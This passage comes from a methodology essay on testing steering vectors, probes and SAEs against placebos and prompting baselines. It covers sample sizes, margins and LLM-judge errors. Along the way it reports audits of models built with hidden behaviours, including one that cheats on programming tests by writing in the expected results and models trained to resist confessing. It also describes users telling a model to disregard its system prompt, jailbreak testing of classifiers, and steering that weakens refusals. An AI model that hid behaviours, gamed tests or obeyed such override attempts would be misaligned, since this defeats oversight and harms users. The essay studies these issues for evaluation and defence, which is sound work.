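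| Reports from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Starting the model's answers, in batches | 51.6% |
| Writing as the user, in batches | 53.2% |
| Continuing raw text, in batches | 58.0% |

In the last three conditions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once and returns all the results. These are black-box tools, but hardly plain questions. No condition used a batch of 100 ordinary questions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the unusual forms of input rather than the number of inputs. The number does seem to matter, because when the investigator had to continue texts one at a time, it never used the tool in two thirds of its runs.

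Whether white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Training | Training against confession | Average effect of five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Within 1 point of zero |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Averaged over the four groups, the effect is less than half a point in either direction. Steering towards honesty lowers this average, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the investigator then pursued. Without it, the other four tools give an average gain of about 3 points. Of these, Sheshadri and colleagues found little benefit from SAEs, and more from *activation oracles* (language models trained to describe activations in words) and from steering towards the answers a model gives when someone else writes the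 opening words.

In one case, SAEs helped reveal a model's scepticism of AI regulation. The investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with SAE features about regulation and government, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 with each of two of the batch tools. The researchers had refined their tools on 12 models, including this one, so these results may overstate how well the tools work.

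The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, often failed to use good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The SAE showed features about the format of competition problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A person or a stronger agent might have learned more from the same features, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is well behind the best models of late 2026.

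The white-box tools were also harder to direct. The investigator could give the batch tools a hint about what to explore, but the SAE and the activation oracle only returned readings from 50 fixed prompts. AuditBench also has no placebo arm, such as readings from the untrained Llama. The study by Cywiński and colleagues suggests that irrelevant readings can lower an auditor's score, so a white-box tool that only matches ordinary chat may be both giving the investigator real information and distracting them.

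The batch tools' lead also depends on how the models were trained. Continuing raw text found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies an average of only about 31% on the models trained on demonstrations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to reproduce such documents when it continues a text, but a model that picked up a bad habit by accident would have none to reproduce. On the most secretive models trained on demonstrations, no tool of either kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

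Investigators may miss some behaviours because the models rarely show them, which makes them hard to find by any method. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen3-14B. Seven passed, meaning that each showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen. Sheshadri and colleagues used a less demanding test and found that all their Llama models showed their behaviours more strongly than the untrained Llama did.

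## How to read the results of both comparisons together

An experiment that compares a technique with both a placebo and a simple baseline also lets readers compare the baseline with the placebo. This third comparison shows whether the test could detect a method that works. The table gives the main outcomes, with invented percentages of bad answers as examples.

| Outcome for the technique | Placebo, technique, prompt | What the team may conclude |
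|---|---|---|
| Beats the placebo and the baseline | 58%, 24%, 34% | The ingredient has an effect, and the technique is the better tool for this task |
| Beats the placebo, matches the baseline within a margin set in advance | 58%, 34%, 34% | The ingredient has an effect, and the choice depends on cost and side effects |
| Beats the placebo, unclear against the baseline | 58%, 36%, 34%, from few prompts | The ingredient has an effect, but the team doesn't know which method is better |
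| Beats the placebo, loses to the baseline | 58%, 46%, 34% | The ingredient has an effect, but the prompt is better for this task |
| Does not beat the placebo, although the baseline does | 58%, 57%, 34% | The test worked and found no sign that the ingredient has an effect |
| Does not beat the placebo, and neither does the baseline | 58%, 57%, 56% | Very little, because the test may have been unable to detect anything |

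A technique that matches the baseline is useful only if it saves some resource, such as computing time or human review. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) sensibly counts a method as more efficient than another if its results are non-inferior and the whole confidence interval for the saving is above zero.

If the baseline beats the placebo, the test can detect an effect as large as the baseline's. But if the baseline prompt removes 24 points of bad behaviour, the test could still miss a technique that removes 4. The team should therefore publish the confidence interval for the technique's effect, which shows how large that effect could plausibly be.

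If neither method beats the placebo, the model may already behave well on these questions, the judge may be missing the behaviour, or the team may have used too few prompts. Before accepting a negative result for steering, Luo and colleagues recommend adding vectors whose alignment with a working direction is known, and reporting how closely a vector must align with that direction before the test detects an effect.

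If the technique beats the placebo but the prompt does not, the test is sensitive enough to detect an effect, and the prompt is probably weak. Beating that prompt is no achievement, so the team should write a better one.

### Why a win over a strong baseline still needs a placebo

Suppose 60% of an unmodified model's answers are sycophantic. A good prompt reduces this to 30% and a steering vector to 20%. The vector's 10-point advantage over a strong baseline does not by itself show that its direction represents sycophancy.

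Now suppose the team adds a random vector of the same size and gets 22%. Perhaps any push of that strength makes the model so vague that it neither agrees nor disagrees with anyone. Let $T$, $P$ and $B$ be the reductions in bad answers from the technique, the placebo and the baseline. Then

$$T - B = (T - P) + (P - B)$$

which here is 40 − 30 = (40 − 38) + (38 − 30). Only 2 of the 10 points come from the learned direction. The other 8 come from disturbing the model, and a team without a placebo arm would have credited all 10 to the direction.

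A steering vector changes the model's activations, while a prompt changes its input, so a comparison between them mixes the effect of the vector's direction with the effects of everything else that differs. Blinded trials of two drugs have less of this problem because both groups go through the same procedure and its effects cancel.

A developer who only wants fewer sycophantic answers may not care, as long as the answers are otherwise good. But they should know that a random vector would work nearly as well and needs no training examples.

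### How many prompts the design needs

Suppose a team expects bad answers to 58% of test prompts with the placebo and 34% with either the technique or the baseline prompt. It wants 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of a positive result if these expectations are right.

For two arms with $n$ separate prompts each and true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

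A difference is significant in a two-sided 5% test if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed differences scatter around the true one, and 80% of them fall no more than 0.84 standard errors below it. The true difference $d$ must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors, which gives

$$n = 2.80^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{d^2}$$

To beat the placebo, the team needs to detect a difference of 24 points:

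$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{0.58 \times 0.42 + 0.34 \times 0.66}{0.24^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.468}{0.0576} \approx 64$$

About 64 prompts per arm are enough. The prompt needs the same number to beat the placebo, because its expected rate is also 34%.

To show that the technique is no more than 5 points worse than the prompt, the team uses a one-sided 2.5% test, which has the same cut-off of 1.96. The worse end of the 95% confidence interval must lie within the margin. If the two methods are really equal, the distance to resolve is the margin itself:

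$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{2 \times 0.34 \times 0.66}{0.05^2} = 7.85 \times \frac{0.4488}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}410$$

The second question needs 22 times as many prompts as the first, mostly because the number required is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, and 5 points is about a fifth of 24. Even 1,410 is optimistic, because if the technique is really 2 points worse than the prompt, the true difference is only 3 points from the margin and the team needs about 3,970 prompts per arm.

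The standard for claiming that the two methods are *equivalent* is stricter still, because the whole interval must lie between −5 and +5 points. If the methods are truly equal, this takes about 1,890 prompts per arm.

### Using the same prompts in every arm

The team can reduce these numbers by giving every arm the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Some questions lead almost any model to agree with the user, and others lead almost none to. Sharing prompts removes the error that arises when one arm happens to get more of the first kind.

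Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a "free" reduction in error and recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. The amount saved depends on how often the two arms get different results on the same prompt. If they have equal overall rates and disagree on a share $p_d$ of the prompts, the sample size for non-inferiority becomes

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_d}{0.05^2}$$

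Two unrelated methods with rates of 34% would disagree on 45% of prompts, so the team would again need 1,410 prompts. If the methods disagree on 20%, the team needs only 628, and if they disagree on 10%, it needs 314. The team gets this saving only if it also analyses the differences prompt by prompt, rather than putting two overall percentages into the formula for separate samples.

A small pilot can estimate the disagreement rate. Guessing it from the difficulty of the questions does not work, as Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found when comparing language models with versions compressed to save memory. At a typical disagreement rate, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 2,164 questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 749 from the harder GPQA, because compression changed fewer of the model's results on GPQA. (Both figures are too low for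 the 80% power that Singh intends. Equivalence requires passing a test in each direction, and with these numbers a model would pass both only about 60% of the time.)

All of these calculations assume that the prompts are independent. If a team writes 141 questions and rewords each ten times, the resulting 1,410 prompts are not independent. Miller gives the example of MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the 2,500 versions as independent gave a standard error for Anthropic's models that was little more than half the correct size, so a study like this would need about 3.5 times as many problems as the simple formula suggests.

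The model's answers also vary by chance, so it may be sycophantic on one attempt and honest on the next. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces this noise. For a hypothetical 198-question test, Miller calculates that averaging ten answers per question instead of using one lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Why a non-significant difference is not a tie

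A team that planned only for the placebo comparison might stop at 64 prompts per arm. Suppose the technique and the prompt then each produce 22 bad answers. The difference is zero, but with separate prompts for each arm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 points better to 16 points worse. The technique might therefore provide only a third of the prompt's 24-point benefit, so the team can't conclude that it "matches prompting".

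An experiment this small would usually miss a real deficit. If the technique's true rate were 44%, 10 points worse than the prompt's, the difference would fail to reach significance about 79% of the time. If the team treated every nonsignificant result as a tie, it would find more ties by using fewer test prompts.

With very large samples, the opposite mistake becomes likely: treating a statistically significant difference as a large one. *NOLLI* (2026), which tests models on puzzles in English and Korean, found statistically significant differences between the languages for four models. None was larger than 4.8 points, and all passed a test of equivalence within 10 points.

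A method can be non-inferior and reliably worse at the same time. If the technique comes out 3 points worse than the prompt with 10,000 prompts per arm, the interval runs from about 1.7 to 4.3 points worse, which is within the 5-point margin but excludes zero. The accurate conclusion is that the technique is slightly worse, by an amount the team had decided in advance to tolerate.

### How to set the margin in advance

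The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) distinguishes two margins in *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016). The larger, M1, is the comparator's entire effect over placebo. The smaller, M2, is the largest loss of that effect that doctors would accept. For a new clot-dissolving drug, regulators estimated from past trials that the old drug lowered the death rate after a heart attack by at least 2.1 percentage points. They required the new drug to keep at least half of that effect, so the margin was 1.05 points.

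M1 is easier for AI researchers to determine, because they can include a placebo arm and measure the baseline's effect directly. In the worked design, that effect is 24 points. They still have to choose M2, and the table shows the consequences of that choice. The last column assumes that the technique and the prompt produce different results on 20% of shared prompts.

| Margin | Least share of the prompt's effect retained | Separate prompts per arm | Shared prompts |
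|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 points | 90% | 5,637 | 2,512 |
| 5 points | 79% | 1,410 | 628 |
| 10 points | 58% | 353 | 157 |
| 12 points | 50% | 245 | 110 |

The draft of the EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects choosing a margin just because the sample is large enough to test it, as a team with 150 prompts might do with 12 points. If a trial of feasible size cannot rule out an important loss, the sponsor should admit that instead of choosing an achievable margin. The EMA also warns that retaining a percentage of the effect does not justify a margin by itself. When the benefit is large, losing half of it is still a large loss.

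A better starting point for choosing the margin is how much harm a failure does. Five extra sycophantic answers per hundred may be tolerable in a recipe assistant but unacceptable in one that discusses medication. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 points for accuracy but advises a smaller one for anyone for whom a wrong action is much worse than a human check. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or the known level of noise, rather than on a round number.

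Margins are also useful for judging side effects. To guard against contrariness, Luo and colleagues decided beforehand that steering must not lower the rate of correct answers to users who were right by 10 points or more. By human ratings, steering DeepSeek-V2-Lite raised the rate of correct answers to mistaken users by 17 points, and the data ruled out a loss of more than 6.3 points when the user was right. On Qwen3-14B, steering caused no detectable loss but no clear gain either.

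Few developers set margins. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original and found that none had a margin set in advance. Meeting a margin chosen afterwards is weak evidence, because the team can pick one that the result already satisfies. A reviewer of *PRISM* (2026), a study of activation interventions in models that use software tools, suggested a margin of 7 points after the results were in. All five comparisons fell within it, but the researchers labelled the analysis exploratory.

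For the same reason, a team whose technique failed to beat prompting shouldn't rewrite its aim as showing that the technique is "comparable to prompting". The EMA considers such a switch rarely acceptable once a trial has begun. A team without a margin can still report the confidence interval and let readers apply their own margin. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) similarly reports the tightest margin its data support.

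### How to correct for several comparisons

The more comparisons a team makes, the more likely it is that one will look significant by chance. If five steering vectors do nothing and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one differs significantly from the placebo at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^5$, or about 23%.

To apply *Holm's method*, a simple correction, the team sorts its $k$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, stopping at the first failure. With four vectors and p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.03 and 0.20, the thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05. The first two vectors pass. The third would have passed without the correction, but its p-value of 0.03 is above the 0.025 threshold, so the team stops there.

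The correction must cover every comparison the team ran, including those it would rather leave out. *evalci* (2026) presents software that applies the correction automatically across all pairs of models. A team that plans for the correction also needs more prompts. With five techniques and the strictest threshold of 0.01, the worked design needs 95 prompts per arm instead of 64 to show that a technique beats the placebo.

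A team with one technique can avoid the correction for multiple tests by setting the order of its tests in advance. It might test whether the technique beats the placebo, then whether it is non-inferior to the baseline, then whether it beats the baseline. Each test can use the full significance threshold as long as the team stops at the first failure. The EMA recommends starting with the effect over placebo, since matching another treatment is of little use if the new one does not work.

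### How to check the LLM judge

Everything so far assumes that the judge counts bad answers correctly. Let $q_1$ be the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of bad answers it flags, and $q_0$ its *specificity*, the share of good answers it passes. If the true rate of bad answers is $\theta$, the judge will report a rate of

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

If the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%, it measures the placebo's true 58% as 58.5% and the technique's 34% as 40.5%. The difference shrinks from 24 points to 18 because such errors multiply every difference by $q_1 + q_0 - 1$, here 0.75. The team then needs 118 prompts per arm instead of 64 to show that the technique beats the placebo. The same errors make non-inferiority easier to claim, since a true shortfall of 6 points is measured as 4.5 and falls within the margin. A poor judge therefore reduces assay sensitivity,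 as missed tablets do in a drug trial.

Judge errors that differ between arms are more dangerous. Suppose prompted answers often open with polite disagreement and then give in, and the judge catches only 75% of the bad ones, compared with 90% for the technique. If 34% of the answers in each arm are truly bad and the judge's specificity is 95%, the measured rates are 28.8% for the prompt and 33.9% for the technique, a gap of 5.1 points that comes entirely from the judge's errors.

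Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend estimating sensitivity and specificity from answers that people have also labelled, then solving for the true rate:

$$\theta = \frac{p - (1-q_0)}{q_1 - (1-q_0)}$$

For the technique in the earlier example, this gives (0.405 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 0.34, as it should. The correction adds uncertainty because the team has to estimate the judge's error rates. In one example with a fairly weak judge, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval less than 10 points wide for a single arm, however many answers the judge had scored. An interval that wide is too imprecise to settle a 5-point margin, so a team may do better to improve the judge first.

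Labels from one arm may not be valid for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions and found that the same judge's value of $q_1 + q_0 - 1$ was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates for only one of them could produce a confident result in favour of the worse model.

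The team should therefore have people label a random sample of answers from each arm without knowing which arm they came from. High overall agreement between the judge and these human labels is not enough. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) works through an invented comparison of two prompts, one of which makes answers shorter. The judge favours long answers and reports a tie, yet its agreement with human labels is 0.83, where 1 is perfect.

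Some judges fail the check. Luo and colleagues required their judge to score an average F1 of 0.80 against three human raters, but it scored 0.56. They based their main conclusions on the human ratings and treated the judge's scores as descriptive.

### A checklist for authors and reviewers

- Before running the experiment, write down the claim, the main outcome, the margin and the reason for choosing it.
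- Run the technique, a placebo and a tuned simple baseline on the same prompts, and score them with the same judge.
- Check that the baseline beats the placebo before interpreting a failure or a tie.
- State how many independent prompts the claim needed and how many the team used.
- Give all three differences with confidence intervals, calculated prompt by prompt.
- Write "matches" only if the interval lies within the margin, and "no clear difference" otherwise.
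- Correct for every comparison the team ran, including abandoned ones.
- Report the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each arm, from blind human labels.
- Publish the score for every prompt in every arm, so that others can repeat the test with a margin of their own.

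## When a technique that loses to prompting is still worth having

A steering vector that removes less sycophancy than a prompt may still take less compute to run or be harder for users to override. ICH notes in E10 that a less effective drug may likewise be safer. Researchers can defend a technique that loses to prompting in at least five ways. An experiment could refute any of these defences, but it often needs to compare the technique with something other than the prompt that won the original comparison.

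| Claimed advantage | Comparison that could refute it |
|---|---|
| Robustness | The technique against a well-placed prompt, with attackers who adapt to each |
| Cost | The technique against other cheap methods, and against the expensive method at the same budget |
| Discovery | The technique against another method that looks for problems nobody has named |
| Combination | The technique added to a good prompt, against the prompt alone |
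| Scientific value | The technique against placebos and rival explanations of its effect |

### Robustness against hostile users

A user can tell the model to ignore a developer's prompt, but can't directly override a steering vector, because the vector is added to the model's activations and not to the conversation. A developer might therefore accept a vector that works less well than a prompt with friendly users if it works better with hostile ones.

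In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this on four of Google's Gemma models. They trained each vector on pairs of answers to the same instruction, one with a given concept and one without, so that the vector could add or suppress the concept. They scored suppression from 0 to 2 with AxBench's harmonic mean, but reversed the concept score so that an answer without the concept got full marks.

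When the requests merely invited the concept, a prompt telling the model to avoid it worked better than the vector on every model. On the largest, the prompt scored 1.258 and the vector 1.031. The researchers then switched to 20 concepts based on rules and had the user explicitly tell the model to disregard its system prompt:

| Gemma model, parameters | Prompt before the user's message | Steering vector |
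|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.774 | 0.808 at layer 10, 0.557 at layer 20 |
| 9 billion | 0.561 | 0.952 at layer 20, 0.518 at layer 31 |
| 12 billion | 0.427 | 0.870 |
| 27 billion | 0.275 | 0.734 |

The prompt gets weaker as the models get larger. Wu, Yu and colleagues suggest that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following the attacker's. The vector did much better on the two largest models, but on each of the smaller ones it lost to the prompt at the later of the two layers. (The prompt's fall from 1.258 to 0.275 on the largest model is not all due to the attack, because the two tests used different concepts and scored them differently.)

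A second attack gave the 12-billion-parameter model a long series of example answers that broke the rule. The vector clearly beat a prompt placed before the user's message but only tied with one placed after it, so testing only the first position would have shown a clear win for steering. However, the later position was worse against direct orders to ignore the prompt, scoring 0.135 on the largest model, and tended to make the model reveal the prompt's text. A strong baseline for this defence must therefore include both positions.

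Both attacks were also designed to defeat prompts. An attacker who faced a steering vector would look for weaknesses in the vector, so a fair test would give attackers equal time against each arm and let them adapt. The developer's instruction should be as secure as the product allows. In the first test it preceded the user's text, and a model trained to give developers' instructions priority might have resisted the attack better.

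### Cost and the right rival for a cheap method

Probes take so little compute to run that a company with millions of conversations may reasonably prefer a fairly good check on all of them to an excellent check on a few.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets. The probes' average AUROC was above 0.91, about as good as that of monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and they used roughly a millionth of the computation. Prompted models with 27 and 70 billion parameters did better.

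The difference is larger at a strict threshold. When each method could wrongly flag only 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Suppose a company has a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are high-stakes. The probe would catch 430 and the language model 550. But if the company could afford to run the language model on only a random tenth of the conversations, the model would catch 55. The company would have to run it on 78% of conversations to match the probe.

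The probe would also raise almost 10,000 false alarms a day, far too many to act on without a second check. McKenzie and colleagues therefore built a *cascade*, in which the probe scores every conversation and a language model checks those with the least certain scores. They also found that as few as 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probes would be used noticeably improved them, and that with more examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter model. The comparison with that model favours the probes, because they did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples.

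Two AI companies have since deployed probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, from Google DeepMind, compares a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The paper's overall error rate counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

| Detector | Overall error | Attacks missed in very long prompts | Attacks missed when rewritten as stories |
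|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6.06% | 20.65% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% | 99.13% | 47.56% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash. This probe scores short stretches of text and keeps the highest score. The simple probe averages over the whole prompt, so it almost always misses a harmful request in hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Flash was a reasonably strong baseline, since the researchers tried eight other prompts and none was significantly better. A cascade of probe and Flash had a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

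Anthropic has similar results. In 2025 it reported that linear probes could match a separate classifier that had 2% as many parameters as the model being guarded. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* then described a system in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage. This system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the company's first system.

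*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system refused 0.05%. The original system had refused 0.38%, but two designs that used more compute and had no probes refused slightly less than the new system, at 0.036% and 0.038%.

Hired testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, they would have found 3.7 on average. If the attempts were independent, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, so here too the saving is more certain than the improvement in security.

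A technique that takes little compute can still lose to one that takes less. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) compares probes that detect false answers with the model's own confidence, measured by the probabilities it gives to the tokens it writes. Confidence requires no training, yet it had the higher AUROC on six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters, even with each probe at its best layer and token position. The probes' one remaining advantage is that they can give a warning before the model writes anything. To test that advantage, a team should compare probes with other signals available at the same moment, such as the length or topic of the question.

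### Discovery without labels

Jørgensen and Hansen describe a sparse autoencoder (SAE) as a set of linear probes without known labels. An ordinary probe detects only what someone thought to train it on, and McKenzie and colleagues warn that a risk nobody anticipated will go unmonitored. If SAEs can reveal such risks, losing to a probe on a known risk hardly counts against them.

Success at tasks with labels hardly counts in favour of SAEs either, and that includes the steering results of Jørgensen and Hansen, which relied on labelled forum posts. SAEs should instead be compared with another discovery method, such as the language-model method of Kempf and colleagues. Audits of models with hidden behaviours are closer to the right test, and SAEs have helped only occasionally in those.

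In a direct test, a team might plant 20 odd behaviours in a set of models. A reviewer who doesn't know the behaviours then reads 50 suggestions from each method and investigates the promising ones. The limit is essential because an SAE with a million features probably has one that vaguely resembles any behaviour. The team should also record the reviewer's hours, since someone has to interpret the features even though training the SAE required no labels.

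Suppose the language model finds 12 of the behaviours and the SAE finds 8. If 7 of those 8 are among the 12, the SAE adds only one. If only 3 are, the two methods together find 17, and an auditor should use both despite the SAE's lower score.

### Adding the technique to a good baseline

A technique that loses to prompting may still succeed in cases where prompting fails. An add-on trial can test this by giving both arms the good prompt and adding the technique to only one. If the technique is a detector, the two arms must also have the same false-alarm rate. Suppose two detectors each miss 20% of attacks and their misses are independent. Flagging everything that either one flags will miss only 4%, but it will also raise nearly twice as many false alarms, and a single detector with a lower threshold would catch more attacks too.

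Cunningham and colleagues ran a careful version of this test on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get dangerous information out of a model. They set each detector and each combination of detectors to refuse 0.1% of a set of ordinary conversations. A linear probe combined with a small classifier let through fewer attacks than either did alone, and fewer than the small classifier combined with an even smaller one, even though the probe used almost no compute.

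The comparison with a pair of classifiers matters because adding any second detector might have helped. The small classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with the other classifier's, which suggests that the probe made different mistakes. The researchers chose each detector's weight using the test data, which normally exaggerates the benefit. But equal weights worked almost as well for the winning pair, so the exaggeration was probably small.

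Combining methods does not always improve accuracy. When McKenzie and colleagues paired their probe with the strongest monitor, the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, the pair used less compute than the monitor alone, but the pair's best accuracy was no higher.

For steering, the natural test is whether adding a vector to a good prompt improves on the prompt alone. *Steer Like the LLM* reported a gain on formatting instructions, although its vectors were made using training examples that the prompt did not include.

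### When the goal is to understand the model

A technique can be useless in a product and still teach researchers something about how models work. Two papers on steering report findings that don't depend on whether it works better than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* used steering to study prompting, and found that common steering methods do not change activations the way a prompt does. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) acknowledges that prompting remains a strong baseline, but derives a connection between the two methods. Under simplifying assumptions, changing one token's activations can affect an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) exactly as adding a token to the prompt would.

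This defence is the least connected to practical performance, so it needs the strictest controls. To support a scientific claim about a vector, researchers should show that the vector outperforms a placebo and test a prediction that could have failed.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) provide an example in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They had noticed that steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy changed how often models answered harmful requests. They suspected that these vectors overlapped with a *refusal direction*, the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If so, vectors that pointed against this direction should make the model refuse less.

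The prediction held for five of six models. With one simple jailbreak, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects on safety in those five models, but only 2% in the smallest model. Removing the refusal component from each vector typically reduced the effect by only 15% to 25% on the larger five models, so that component caused a fairly small part of the effect despite the almost complete correlation.

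Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers restore what was removed. Removing a component also shortens the vector, so the matching placebo removes an equally large component from the same vector in some other direction.

### The same standard for harms

Opponents of a technique can make the same mistake in reverse, by measuring its side effects and assuming that the alternative has none. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) studied two vectors that a developer might well want to use. One made models less likely to refuse harmless requests, and the other made them answer in JSON, a standard data format. The researchers built both from harmless examples, then gave the steered models 400 harmful requests without any jailbreak. The table shows the most striking result for each vector.

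| Vector and model | Intended benefit | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance, Llama-3-8B | Harmless requests refused: 2% to 0% | 2% to 38.5% |
| JSON, Llama-2-7B | Valid JSON: 61% to 74% | 0% to 11.5% |

The first is a very poor trade-off, since the vector cut needless refusals by two percentage points but raised harmful answers by 36.5 points. It may also be avoidable. When Xiong and colleagues built the vector from both harmless requests paired with helpful answers and harmful requests paired with refusals, Llama-3-8B answered 5% of the harmful requests, up from 4% without steering. Refusals of harmless requests still fell, from 2% to 1%.

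The measured size of the harm depends heavily on the judge. On another set of harmful requests, one automated judge found that compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11%, while a different judge found a fall from 86% to 30%.

Li and colleagues tested a wider range of vectors on models with up to 32 billion parameters. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the share of harmful requests answered by less than 15 percentage points. With simple jailbreaks, the change ranged from an increase of 57 points to a decrease of 50. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models less safe. A vector that reduces sycophancy might therefore make models refuse more harmful requests, but it would probably make them refuse some harmless ones too, since the one refusal-strengthening vector tested on harmless requests sharply increased needless refusals.

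Neither team's main experiments include a prompt with the same goal as the vector, so they show that steering can weaken refusals but not that it is more dangerous than prompting. An instruction to be as helpful as possible, or to answer only in JSON, might have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier findings that fine-tuning on harmless data and steering with random vectors can also weaken refusals. A full comparison would therefore include an unmodified model, a random vector, the learned vector and an instruction, with the last two adjusted to give the same benefit. The better of those two would be the one with which the model answers fewer harmful requests.

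*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with fine-tuning, but for a goal that was harmful from the start. The researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, took the average change in its activations as a steering vector, and added it to the original model. The steered model gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, more often overall than the fine-tuned one. But they had multiplied the vector by three, so the comparison does not show that steering is worse at equal strength.

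### Naming the advantage before the test

With this many possible defences, a team can nearly always find one after its technique has lost. It can also nearly always find a category within a benchmark where the technique did well. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering with prompting on five kinds of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting the same model, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. The researchers suggest that steering works well for a model's general dispositions but badly for behaviour that requires specific knowledge.

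They may be right, and they report the losses too. But suppose two methods are equally good in all five categories and chance alone decides which one leads in each. Each method then has a probability of $1 - (1/2)^5$, or about 97%, of leading in at least one category. A less careful team could publish only the category its technique won and describe that as the technique's purpose.

To prevent this, the team should write down the advantage it expects before running the comparison, along with the rival, the measure and the result that would count as failure. A team building a probe might promise that it will catch at least 75% as many high-stakes conversations as the best language model, with the same rate of false alarms and less than a hundredth of the compute. The probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught 43% of these conversations and the best language model caught 55%, a ratio of 78%, so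 the probe would have met that threshold but missed one of 80%. Either threshold is defensible, but only if the team sets it before seeing the results.

A vector that resists hostile users is little help if it makes answers to everyone else much worse. If a team claims robustness, its statement should therefore also set a non-inferiority margin for ordinary conversations, which limits how much worse those answers can be.

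Teams will sometimes find a real advantage they did not expect. They should report it as a hypothesis and test it on new data. To test the idea about dispositions, for example, researchers could list 20 new behaviours, predict for each whether steering or prompting will work better, and publish the predictions before running either method.
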